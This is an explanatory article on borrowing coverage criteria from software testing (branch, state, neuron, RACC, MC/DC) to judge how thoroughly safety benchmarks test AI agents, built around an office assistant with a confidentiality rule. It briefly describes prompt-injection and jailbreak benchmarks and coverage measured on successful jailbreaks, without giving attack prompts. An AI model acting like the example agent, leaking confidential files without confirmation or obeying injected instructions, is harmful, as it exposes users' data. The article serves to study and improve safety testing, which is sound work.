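# Coverage criteria from software testing applied to the safety evaluation of AI agents

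## What a coverage score measures, and what a safety benchmark leaves unsaid

In software engineering, test coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Testers choose a kind of item in the program, such as lines of code or outcomes of if-statements, and divide the number of items the tests reached by the total number. Most widely used programming languages have tools that do this automatically. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires one form of coverage before it approves software for aircraft, as Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) note in *Coverage and Its Discontents*.

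An AI agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. Developers test the safety of agents with benchmarks, which are sets of prepared tasks, and count how often the agent misbehaves on them. That count doesn't show how much of the agent's possible behavior came up in the tasks. A coverage score seems a natural way to measure this, but whether it works for agents depends on what it measures in ordinary software.

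### Requirements and scores

Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, surveyed two decades of research on the subject and gave the notion a formal shape. For them a criterion is a function that takes a program, a specification (a statement of what the program should do) and a set of tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For most criteria the function has two steps. A coverage criterion first turns the program or its specification into a list of test requirements, each of them one item that the tests must exercise. The coverage score of a test suite is then

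score = (requirements that the suite exercises) / (all requirements on the list)

Testers use the score as a measurement, or they fix a threshold and stop testing once the suite reaches it.

A six-line program can illustrate the three best-known criteria. It divides 100 megabytes of storage among the copies of a document and takes two true-or-false inputs, `archived` and `expired`.

```
1  copies = 1
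2  if archived:
3      copies = copies + 1
4  if expired:
5      copies = copies - 1
6  return 100 / copies
```

Statement coverage has one requirement per statement, so the list has six entries. A single test with both inputs true runs all six. Branch coverage has one requirement per outcome of a decision. The two if-statements have two outcomes each, for a total of four, and the same test reaches only two of them. A second test with both inputs false reaches the other two. Path coverage has one requirement per complete route from the first line to the last. This example has four routes, one for each combination of inputs, and the number doubles with each additional if-statement of this kind.

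The program also contains a fault. If the document has expired and nobody archived it, `copies` is zero and the last line divides by zero. The table gives the scores of five test suites, where TF is a test with `archived` true and `expired` false, and so on.

| Test suite | Statements | Branches | Paths | Crash found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no |
| TT, TF | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no |
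| TT, FF | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no |
| TF, FT | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | yes |
| TT, TF, FT, FF | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes |

The suites "TT, FF" and "TF, FT" have identical scores on all three criteria, but only one triggers the crash.

Criteria differ in strictness, and testers compare them by subsumption. One criterion subsumes another if, for any program and specification, every test suite that fully satisfies the first also fully satisfies the second. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage because every branch lies on some complete path. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage for a similar reason. Subsumption applies only to full scores. In the table, "TT, TF" and "TT, FF" both cover half the paths, but their branch scores are 3 of 4 and 4 of 4.

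Subsumption is also a weaker reason to prefer a criterion than it looks. Zhu and colleagues report a proof by Frankl and Weyuker that a criterion which subsumes another is not always better at detecting faults. Zhu later proved that it is better when testers write their tests without looking at the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. That proof does not cover tests written to satisfy the criterion.

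A larger test suite does not necessarily have a higher coverage score. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) describes an 18-statement function that decodes text from web forms. A suite of three tests covers 17 of the statements, or 94 percent, while a different suite with one test, a longer and more varied string, covers all 18. Likewise, a benchmark with a thousand tasks may cover less than one with fifty.

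The denominator of a coverage score can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a number to 0 if it is below 0, and then sets it to 10 if it is above 10. The two conditions give four possible paths, but no input can make both conditions true, so one path can never run and the best achievable score is 3 out of 4. Testers can't always exclude such items from the count, because no general procedure can decide whether a given statement in a program is reachable. *Structural Testing* describes two ways to handle this: accept a target below 100 percent, or have somebody justify each uncovered item by hand. The aviation standards use the second.

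### Run, checked, free of faults

A coverage score measures only the share of listed items that the tests ran. A reader can mistake "100 percent coverage" for a claim that somebody checked the results or that no fault is left.

An oracle is whatever determines whether an exercised behaviour was acceptable. It may be a line in the test that compares the output with an expected value, or a person who reads the output. Some oracles take no effort to build, such as one that only detects crashes. Others are about as hard to build as the program itself. Groce and colleagues give the example of a file system, where the easiest way to find out whether it works properly is to compare it with another file system that does. Coverage is independent of the oracle, and Zhu and colleagues state explicitly that the degree of adequacy does not depend on the outcome of checking the outputs.

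In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) found a test in a mature open-source library that fed valid inputs to a parser and ran 83 percent of its statements, but never checked what the parser returned. They proposed a stricter measure, checked coverage, which traces backwards from each check in the test code and counts only the statements that influenced the checked value. By this measure the parser test scored 0 percent, and adding one line to check that the result was not empty raised the score to 65 percent. Across seven open-source Java projects, statement coverage averaged 67 percent and checked coverage 43 percent. Some of that difference is an artefact, because in the project with the widest gap, part of the work happened in memory that their tracing tool could not follow.

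In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026) define the oracle gap as the statements that tests run but that do not directly cause any check to pass or fail. Their opening example is a function that wraps text in an opening and a closing tag. The test checks only for the closing tag, so it would still pass if a programmer deleted the line that inserts the text.

A test suite can run all the code, check every result and still miss a fault. In the decoding function from *Structural Testing*, one line multiplies a digit by 16. If a programmer types 6 by mistake, every test in which the digit is 0 runs the faulty line, gets the right answer and passes. Code coverage also can't show that a required step is missing. If the specification had required the function to skip control characters and the programmer forgot, tests could still cover every existing line. Testers call this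 omission a missing path fault, and it is one reason some criteria draw their requirements from the specification instead of the code.

Groce and colleagues explain that testers use coverage as a substitute because they cannot directly measure whether a suite will detect enough faults. That would require a list of all the faults, and anyone who had the list would not need the tests. Coverage is also practical because it still gives a number when every test passes. Experimenters have long disputed how good a substitute it is.

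### Agents and their benchmarks

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The scaffold first gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The scaffold runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is the trajectory. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testers must work from the trajectory, in which they include the model's written reasoning, because many failures are visible nowhere else. For example, an agent may send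 a file to the wrong person and still finish with a good summary of the file.

An agent differs from the six-line program in at least two ways. The program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, but an agent may act differently on the next run, so a single run of a test exercises only one of the trajectories the test could produce. The oracle is also harder to write, because several quite different trajectories can be equally acceptable, and it is often a second model acting as judge.

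Safety benchmarks for agents commonly report their results as a rate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of these benchmarks and quotes some of the best-known results. On ToolEmu, which tests for mistakes in tool use, even the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time. On InjecAgent, which puts hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, an agent built on GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24 to 47 percent of cases. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 percent of harmful tasks without a jailbreak. These models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate the form such results take. Each rate divides by the number of trials run, whereas a coverage score divides by the number of things that could have been tried, so neither can be calculated from the other.

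Li and colleagues looked at coverage in a looser sense. They drew up ten categories of risk and recorded which ones each benchmark addresses. They concluded that such counts often overstate the depth of the evaluation, as one would expect when a category counts as covered however few of its cases a benchmark contains. They also ran twelve models through four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement. The value was 0.10, and they found no evidence of agreement. This makes it hard to read a safe rate from a single benchmark as a fact about the agent in general. Because the four benchmarks tested different kinds of risk, the result doesn't prove that any of them covered its own subject poorly.

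### An office assistant with one rule

An office assistant agent will serve as the example for this problem and for every criterion that follows. It has five tools: `search_mail`, `read_file`, `send_mail`, `delete_file` and `ask_user`. It also has one safety constraint, meaning a rule that marks some trajectories as violations. The agent must not send confidential content outside the company unless the user has confirmed.

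Suppose the user writes "send Dana the draft budget". The budget is confidential, and the user's mail contains two people called Dana, one in the finance department and one at a supplier. The assistant searches the mail, reads the file and sends it. Sending it to finance is allowed, but sending it to the supplier breaks the rule, even though the assistant uses the same tools in the same order and only the address differs. Now suppose the assistant calls `ask_user` before sending the file to the supplier. Sending it is allowed if the user answers yes and a violation if the user answers no, though the tool calls and their arguments can be identical in both cases. Both mistakes are plausible. Li and colleagues name wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an email, as the most common failure in executing tool calls, and they identify irreversible actions without confirmation as especially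 consequential.

A benchmark for this assistant might consist of 200 tasks that each ask it to find and summarise a message. The result might well be 200 safe runs out of 200. But the assistant never called `send_mail`, so it had no chance to break the rule, and the perfect rate is no evidence of whether it would.

Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy, and that practitioners rely on edge cases, sampled trajectories and project-specific failure thresholds. A coverage score for agents, whether it replaced the rate or was reported alongside it, would have to meet three conditions that ordinary statement coverage meets automatically.

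1. Somebody can write down the list of requirements. For the assistant a list of tools has five entries. A list of all the emails it might compose has no practical end, and a score with no denominator is not a score.
2. Testers can observe whether a run exercised each item. Zhu and colleagues point out that a criterion fixes what testers must record: a log of executed statements is not enough for path coverage, which needs the order as well. The assistant's scaffold can log every tool call. It has no direct record of whether the model took the budget to be confidential.
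3. There is a reason to think that unexercised items hide violations. For statements the reason is simple, since a faulty line cannot cause a failure until something runs it.

The last condition is easy to forget because a list that meets only the other two still produces a plausible percentage. For example, one could count how many of the 26 letters the assistant has used to begin an email. The list is short and the letters are easy to observe, but nobody has grounds to believe that an email's first letter affects whether it leaks confidential files. The grounds for including `send_mail` are as good as those for including a line of code, because a suite that never triggers the tool cannot reveal a violation of the rule. But once a suite triggers the tool, the requirement counts as exercised, even if every message in every test went to finance.

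## State coverage: what counts as a state of an agent

Whether a call to `send_mail` breaks the office assistant's rule depends on what the assistant has already read, who will receive the message and what the user has said. In ordinary software, testers would look for this information in the program's state, which consists of the current values of its variables and its position in the code. State coverage is the share of a system's possible states that a test suite has visited. To apply it to an agent, testers first have to decide where the agent's state is.

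### Four candidates

The table lists what each of four candidates contains at one moment in the task "send Dana the draft budget", just after the assistant has read the file.

| Candidate | Contents at this moment |
|---|---|
| Variables of the scaffold | two steps taken, last tool `read_file`, waiting for the model |
| Environment | all files and mailboxes, unchanged since the start |
| Text in the model's context | the request, the search results with both Danas, the full text of the budget |
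| Activations inside the network | thousands of numbers per layer for each piece of that text |

The scaffold's variables are few and easy to log, but they have the same values whether the assistant has just read a confidential file or the canteen menu. The environment matters for some rules, such as a ban on deleting the only copy of a file, but it doesn't help with the confidentiality rule, because reading a file doesn't change it. Only the context and the activations, which the model computes from the context, depend on what the assistant has read.

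Most agents do use the context as their state, according to Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They write the context at step t as

c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)

where each o is something the agent observed and each a is an action it took. The formula is simply the whole history of the run. An agent that keeps all of it can't lose anything relevant, which is why designers like it.

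If every distinct context counts as a state, the number of states visited measures only how long the testers ran the agent. The context grows at every step, so a run never visits the same one twice. Two runs share a context only if every earlier action and result matched word for word. If the assistant searches for "Dana budget" in one run and "budget Dana" in another, the two runs have no later state in common. A suite of 200 different six-step tasks therefore visits 1,200 states, and a suite of 400 visits 2,400. Dividing the count by the number of possible contexts doesn't help either, because an agent's state space is effectively infinite, according to Bhardwaj (2026), whose testing framework *AgentAssay* has state coverage as one of its five coverage measures.

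### Coverage under an abstraction

Testers get around this with an abstraction, a function that groups many concrete states into one class. Coverage then becomes

state coverage = (classes that the suite visited) / (classes that the agent can reach)

Suppose the assistant works with three folders, Inbox, Projects and Finance. The simplest abstraction records only which folder is open, so it has three classes. A finer one also records whether the assistant has read a confidential file since the start of the run, which gives six classes. The assistant can reach all six, because Finance also contains harmless files and the assistant can return to the other folders after reading a confidential one. The next table shows the coverage of a suite of three tasks under each abstraction.

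| Task | Folder only | Folder, and confidential content read? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the canteen menu | Inbox | Inbox, no |
| Summarise the meeting notes | Projects | Projects, no |
| Check a date in the holiday calendar | Finance | Finance, no |
| Score | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

The suite scores 100 percent under the folder abstraction, but it visited none of the three classes marked "yes". A violation is possible only in those classes, because the assistant can't leak a secret it has never read. The finer abstraction at least exposes this gap. A fourth task, "summarise the draft budget", would raise the suite's score under that abstraction to 4 of 6.

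Even covering all six classes would not show that anybody tested the rule, because the assistant could pass through them all without sending an email. Testers would have to combine the states with a monitor that tracks the safety constraint throughout the run.

An abstraction's purpose determines what it should preserve. Chittepu and colleagues start from a classification that Lihong Li and others published in 2006 for research on sequential decisions. The strictest kind of abstraction merges two states only if they bring the same rewards and lead next to the same classes of states. A looser kind merges them if each action has the same value in both. The loosest requires only that a given decision-maker would choose the same action in both.

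Chittepu and colleagues relax the requirement further, asking only that the agent keep succeeding at its tasks. They used a language model to search for short programs that replace the context with a compact record and update it at each step. On two collections of text-based tasks, the programs cut the average input to the model by up to 71 and 57 percent, with no systematic change in the success rate. So much of the context had little effect on success, at least in those tasks. But a program chosen this way could discard the fact that the budget is confidential, because the email reaches someone called Dana with or without that fact.

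An abstraction for testing a safety constraint must instead put two states in the same class only if the same next actions would break the constraint in both. The folder abstraction fails this requirement because emailing the supplier a summary of everything read so far is harmless before the assistant opens the budget and a violation afterwards. The finer abstraction also fails because it doesn't separate runs in which the user has confirmed from runs in which they haven't. Adding confirmation as a third factor gives up to 12 classes, and each further yes-or-no factor can double that number.

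Counting a class as covered after one visit makes sense only if the agent behaves in much the same way throughout the class. Testers call this the homogeneity assumption, which holds that either every input in a class triggers a failure or none does. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), the assumption does not hold for neural networks on adversarial inputs, which are altered to make the network fail. An agent may well violate it even without an adversary. The assistant might ask for confirmation when it has just read the budget but not when it read the budget forty steps earlier, although both runs are in the class "Inbox, yes".

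Testers of web applications have faced the same choice for longer, because a tool that clicks through a site needs a rule for when two pages are the same state. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) compares six such rules, or abstractions, in two tools, Crawljax and WebExplor, by measuring how much of the site's code each combination ran. The abstractions produced different numbers of states from the same pages, and none had the best average result in both tools. Crawljax did better with fine abstractions that produced many states. Testers of agents have no equally simple measure for choosing an abstraction, because the model's decisions are not written down as code.

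### The unknown denominator

The six classes in the example are easy to list because the example fixes the folders in advance. In a real company, staff create new folders, strangers send email, and any message may contain an instruction that leads the assistant into a state nobody expected.

The source code lists every statement, so the denominator for statement coverage can be too large but not too small. No such list exists for the classes that an agent can reach in an open environment, so an estimated denominator can also be too small, which makes the score too high. Statistical methods can estimate how much remains unseen, but they depend on how testers sampled the runs.

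Some testers divide by the number of classes reached so far. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, an agent that tests online role-playing games. TITAN visited on average 73.26 percent of what its developers call the "combined unique state space", which appears to mean all the abstract states that the compared methods reached between them. A figure like this can rank methods against each other, but it doesn't account for states that none of them reached, so a method measured alone always scores 100 percent. The score also depends on which other methods are included. If method A has reached 40 classes, method B has reached 30, and together they have reached 50, A scores 80 percent. If a method C is then added and finds 50 new classes, A's score falls to 40 percent, although A and its tests have not changed.

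The alternative is to define states by categories that a person chooses in advance. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) presents Neo, a system that generates test conversations. The paper describes a conversation's state by several dimensions and multiplies the number of values in each to get the total number of states. It calls this total an upper bound because some combinations make no sense in practice. But the bound covers only combinations of the chosen dimensions. If no dimension records whether a conversation contains confidential content, conversations with and without it can count as the same state. The total also covers only situations that the tester can set up, and an agent may reach others on its own.

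### Neuron coverage

The fourth candidate, the activations, seems to avoid the problem, because a neural network has a known number of neurons. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a criterion based on this number and applied it to networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Each neuron computes one output number from its inputs and counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold.

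neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

In DeepXplore's worked example, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a toy network, so its neuron coverage is 62.5 percent. The paper introduces this measure because code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. In most of the systems tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated less than 10 percent of the neurons.

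DeepXplore altered test inputs step by step to activate neurons that no test had activated yet and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. Disagreement served as the test oracle, since at least one network had to be wrong. The method found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network turned correctly on one image but turned into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

It is hard to tell from this how much neuron coverage contributed, because the search also looked for errors directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage in such work more likely came from the adversarial search.

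In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined the link more directly. They took two standard attack algorithms, which change an input slightly until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that makes the activations more even and so raises neuron coverage. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and checked whether suites with higher coverage contained more successful attacks. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. They warn against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but they don't claim that it is useless, and they point out that their results are correlations.

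The score also depends heavily on the threshold. In their toy network of six neurons, coverage falls from 67 percent to 17 percent when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

Several other studies of image networks, cited in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network misclassified, although coverage rose with adversarial inputs. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that high neuron coverage may only mean the test set has the same biases as the training set. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no neurons for snow, and a test set without snow could still activate every neuron.

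Knowing the total number of neurons did not make neuron coverage a good criterion. It meets the first two of the three conditions for a useful score, since testers can list the neurons and observe them. It fails the third because testers lack a reason to think that an inactive neuron hides a failure.

### RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that reason for language models in *RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria). RACC counts activation patterns related to harmful requests rather than all neurons.

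The method begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories of harm. Wei and colleagues run each prompt through the model and read its hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They use layers 15 to 18 of 32 and average the resulting scores.

For each layer, they subtract the mean of the 100 hidden states and apply principal component analysis. This standard technique finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They keep the top 64. Any other prompt x then gets a value on each direction j,

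f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the mean of the calibration set and v_j is the direction. The value expresses how far the prompt lies from the average harmful prompt along that direction.

Three of the six criteria use the directions one at a time, and the other three use combinations of them. For two of the combination criteria, Wei and colleagues sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters of similar values.

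| Criterion | What a prompt must do to exercise an item | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | exceed a value of 5 on a direction | 64 directions |
| Top-k feature coverage | have a direction among its two strongest | 64 directions |
| Feature intensity coverage | fall into one of ten value ranges on a direction | 640 ranges |
| Semantic cluster coverage | lie closer to a cluster's centre than to any other | 32 clusters |
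| Pairwise concept coverage | exceed 2.5 on two directions at once | 2,016 pairs |
| Cluster boundary coverage | belong to a cluster but lie more than 8 units from its centre | 32 clusters |

Because the calibration set contains no harmless prompts, the analysis shows how harmful prompts differ from each other but not what separates them from harmless ones. A direction could reflect wording or length rather than anything related to safety. For one model, Wei and colleagues inspected five of the ten leading directions and found that the highest-scoring prompts on each shared a theme, such as deception, weapons or self-harm. A connection with safety is therefore plausible for those five.

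The tests compared RACC with five neuron-based criteria, including neuron coverage, on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) and two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. On both benchmarks, ordinary neuron coverage was already at 99 or 100 percent for a plain suite of harmful prompts, so it had practically no room to rise.

The main experiment added equal numbers of four kinds of prompts to the plain suite. By the paper's standard, coverage under a good criterion should rise most for successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. It should rise less for ordinary harmful prompts, and hardly at all for harmless prompts or paraphrases of prompts already in the suite. The table gives the average change across the three models, with the six RACC criteria combined into one figure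 and the five neuron criteria into another.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |

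RACC ranks the four suites in the desired order on both benchmarks. Scores on the neuron criteria rise most when harmless prompts are added, presumably because any unfamiliar text activates something new. When Wei and colleagues replaced part of the plain suite with harmless prompts instead of adding them, the RACC score fell by 4.90 percent on SorryBench and the neuron score rose by 16.76 percent.

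The evidence that RACC recognises jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, the neuron criteria rose more for jailbreaks than RACC did. RACC's increases for jailbreaks and for further ordinary prompts differed by less than two percentage points there, and for Vicuna they were almost identical (7.63 against 7.62 percent). In a separate analysis of Vicuna on SorryBench that varied the thresholds, five of the six criteria rose less for jailbreaks than for ordinary prompts at the default settings, although Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks gained consistently more on the three single-direction criteria. Saturation is also a problem for RACC, because on Qwen two of the six criteria were at 99 or 100 percent before anyone added a prompt.

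RACC did better as a tool for choosing tests. In one experiment, half of the candidates were paraphrases or harmless prompts, and each method ranked batches by how much coverage they would add. On SorryBench, after half the batches had been chosen, about 75 percent of the prompts selected by the single-direction criteria were useful, compared with 25 percent for the neuron criteria and about 50 percent expected from random choice. In another experiment, 70 percent of the candidates were failed attacks. The first half of the RACC rankings contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron ranking.

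The RACC score also rises with the variety of the prompts. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, raising the number of harm categories from two to ten increased the RACC score by 52 percent and the neuron score by 1 percent.

RACC's denominator still depends on which harms somebody thought to include. The 64 directions and 32 clusters come from the 100 calibration prompts, so a kind of harm missing from those prompts may have no item on the list. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and then scored suites drawn from two other categories. The combined score was 25 percent lower than for suites from the calibrated categories, and the score for the three combination criteria was 34 percent lower. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also means that a full score shows coverage only of the harms represented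 in the calibration set.

RACC needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies generally don't provide when they offer the model only as an online service. Wei and colleagues tested RACC on models with up to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether it works on much larger ones.

A more basic limit for agents is that RACC tests responses to single prompts, and none of its experiments involves tool calls or long trajectories. A tester could read an agent's hidden state at every step of a run, and some direction in it might reflect whether the context contains something confidential. But RACC is currently calibrated to detect harmful requests, and "send Dana the draft budget" is an ordinary office request. Such prompts are meant to add almost nothing to the score, so a suite of office tasks would probably score low even if the agent emailed the budget to the supplier in one of them.

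## Branch coverage: the scaffold's code and the model's choices

An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so testers can measure its branch coverage with the same tools they use for any other program. A simplified scaffold for the office assistant repeats these lines until it returns an answer:

```
1   reply = ask_model(context)
2   if reply.tool is None:
3       return reply.text
4   if reply.tool not in permitted_tools:
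5       result = "not permitted"
6   else:
7       result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
8       if result is an error:
9           result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
10  context = context + reply + result
```

The three if-statements have six outcomes. Suppose a user asks what is for lunch, and the assistant reads the canteen menu and answers. The run takes both outcomes of line 2, because the model first requests a tool and then gives an answer. It takes one outcome each of lines 4 and 8, so the score is 4 of 6. Now suppose the assistant reads the draft budget and emails it to the supplier without asking. The score is again 4 of 6, with the same four outcomes, because the scaffold passes along the file name and the address without checking them.

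The two remaining branch outcomes occur when the assistant requests a tool that isn't permitted and when a tool fails. A tester who adds both cases reaches 100% branch coverage, even though the assistant may never have sent an email during testing.

### New branches and new behaviour

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, make a general argument against using branch coverage to explore what an agent can do. In an ordinary program, an input that reaches a new branch is probably making the program do something new, so many automated testing tools keep such inputs and try variations of them. But an agent's distinct behaviours come from the neural network, not from the code around it, so Zhang and colleagues see no reason to expect that reaching more branches means finding more behaviours. For example, they say that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs the same code whether the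 model decides to read a file or to modify one.

That example is not quite right, because the functions that read and write files contain different code, and a coverage tool that included them would record the difference. The argument is stronger when the model uses one tool on two different files, the case that matters for the confidentiality rule. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the claim directly. They compared a search guided by tool-call sequences with searches without that guidance, but not with a search guided by branch coverage.

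Even if the argument is correct, it only limits what a high score can show. A low score still means that nobody has tested part of the scaffold, and that part can cause harm even if the model makes no mistake.

### What branch coverage finds in a scaffold

Line 9 of the example has a fault of this kind. A mail server might deliver a message and then time out before confirming it. The scaffold would treat this as an error and send the message again. A test can reveal the duplicate only if a tool call fails and line 9 runs. The failing tool must also be `send_mail`, since repeating a search does no harm.

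Real scaffolds have many such branches, and most of them go untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the developers' own tests in ten popular open-source agents. On average, the tests covered 37 percent of all branches and 41 percent of the branches in code that depends on the model's output. Coverage of these model-dependent branches ranged from 7 percent in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 83 percent in Kimi Code, a coding agent. The researchers also put small artificial faults into the model-dependent code, and the tests caught a third of them on average. Some of the missed faults were in code that the tests did run.

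To find out what these branches do, the researchers classified 700 if-conditions that depend on the model's output. The table gives four of their six categories.

| What the condition deals with | Conditions in sample | All outcomes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls requested by the model | 165 | 63 (38%) |
| Control of the agent's workflow | 98 | 14 (14%) |
| Results that come back from tools | 87 | 16 (18%) |
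| Recovery from errors | 51 | 9 (18%) |

A separate classification of the same 700 conditions included 30 permission checks, and tests covered both outcomes of 15 of them, the best result for any type of check. Xiong and colleagues suggest that permission checks are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns yes or no. Such a test shows that the scaffold enforces a refusal, but not that the real policy refuses the right requests.

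The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code of this kind. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The scaffold was supposed to mask passwords and other secrets before saving a record of the run, but it left secrets unmasked if they were in a list inside another list. The model did nothing wrong, so a benchmark that evaluates only the model's actions could easily miss the leak.

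However, reaching the code was not enough to find most bugs. Of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester's tests exposed only 43, even though it was given the function or class that contained each one.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test the scaffold's code. They record every step of a run, replace the model with a mock that returns replies written by the tester, and check the recorded steps automatically. These tests can check whether one user can read another user's stored data, or whether the scaffold passes the right arguments to a tool. A tester can also script only the start of a conversation and then switch to the real model. In one test of a driver assistance agent, scripted replies lead up to a request for winter tyres, and the real model must then book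 the appointment.

The coverage report for that agent gives a combined total of 96 percent for statements and branches. The tests ran 135 of 136 statements, but the figures imply that they covered only 14 of 20 branch outcomes, or 70 percent. Kohl and colleagues report that the method helped their developers find the causes of failures faster, but they didn't measure the benefit.

With a mock, a tester can reach any branch that depends on the model's reply, including branches the real model would almost never trigger. Mocks are therefore useful for testing the scaffold, but the resulting coverage score contains no information about what the model would choose.

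### Counting the model's choices

An alternative is to treat the model's choices as the branches. Each step at which the model chooses an action is a decision point, and the available actions are its outcomes. The office assistant has six possible outcomes at every step, since it can call one of five tools or give a final answer. Coverage is the share of outcomes that the model has chosen at least once.

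Testers still need an abstraction to decide when two steps count as the same decision point. With the six classes from the folder example, which combine the open folder with whether the assistant has read anything confidential, there are 6 × 6 = 36 outcomes. Reading the canteen menu and answering covers two of them. Unlike the scaffold's branches, these outcomes distinguish calling `send_mail` before reading the budget from calling it afterwards.

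But the outcomes of a decision point are harder to reach deliberately than those of an if-statement. With the condition `if archived`, the tester can see exactly what to change to get the other outcome. If the condition depends on earlier calculations, the tester can work backwards through the code to a suitable input. The model's choice has no written condition to negate. If the assistant asks for confirmation before sending the budget, the tester can only guess what would make it send the file straight away. It might take a more urgent request, a longer conversation or a different file name. If none of these works, the tester doesn't know whether the outcome is impossible or just rare.

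The same input can also lead to different outcomes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models. Depending on the model, the ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools. The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the choice of tools. Most of that variation was harmless, such as different search terms or date formats, but a different email recipient could cause harm.

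How soon the runs diverge depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports ten runs of 100 tasks on each of four models. By the second step, runs had diverged in 19 percent of tasks overall, but in 51 percent for the Llama model.

Turning off random sampling doesn't fully solve the problem. Models normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A temperature of 0 removes this random choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a model on the same programming task at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens, then diverged and ended in opposite outcomes. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), rounding in the arithmetic and hardware differences can cause such variation even when the agent's history is fixed.

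A suite's decision-point coverage can therefore change between runs even if the tests and the agent stay the same. If the assistant asks for confirmation in nine runs out of ten and sends the file in the tenth, a single run will probably cover `ask_user` and miss `send_mail`. Finding a rarer choice may take many runs.

### MC/DC: testing the conditions of the rule

Because the safety constraint has a written condition and the model's choice does not, testers can apply a coverage criterion to the constraint instead of the agent. The most suitable criterion is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is required for the most critical class of flight software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it in detail.

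A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not". A decision is a single condition or several combined with such words. A line that calculates a true-or-false value contains a decision even if it isn't an if-statement. MC/DC requires tests in which the decision takes both outcomes, each condition takes both values, and each condition is shown to affect the outcome on its own. Testers usually show this effect with two tests that differ only in that condition and have opposite outcomes.

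The assistant's rule can be written as a decision with three conditions:

forbidden = (recipient is external) AND (content is confidential) AND (no confirmation was given)

Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In one test all three conditions are true, and in each of the other three exactly one is false.

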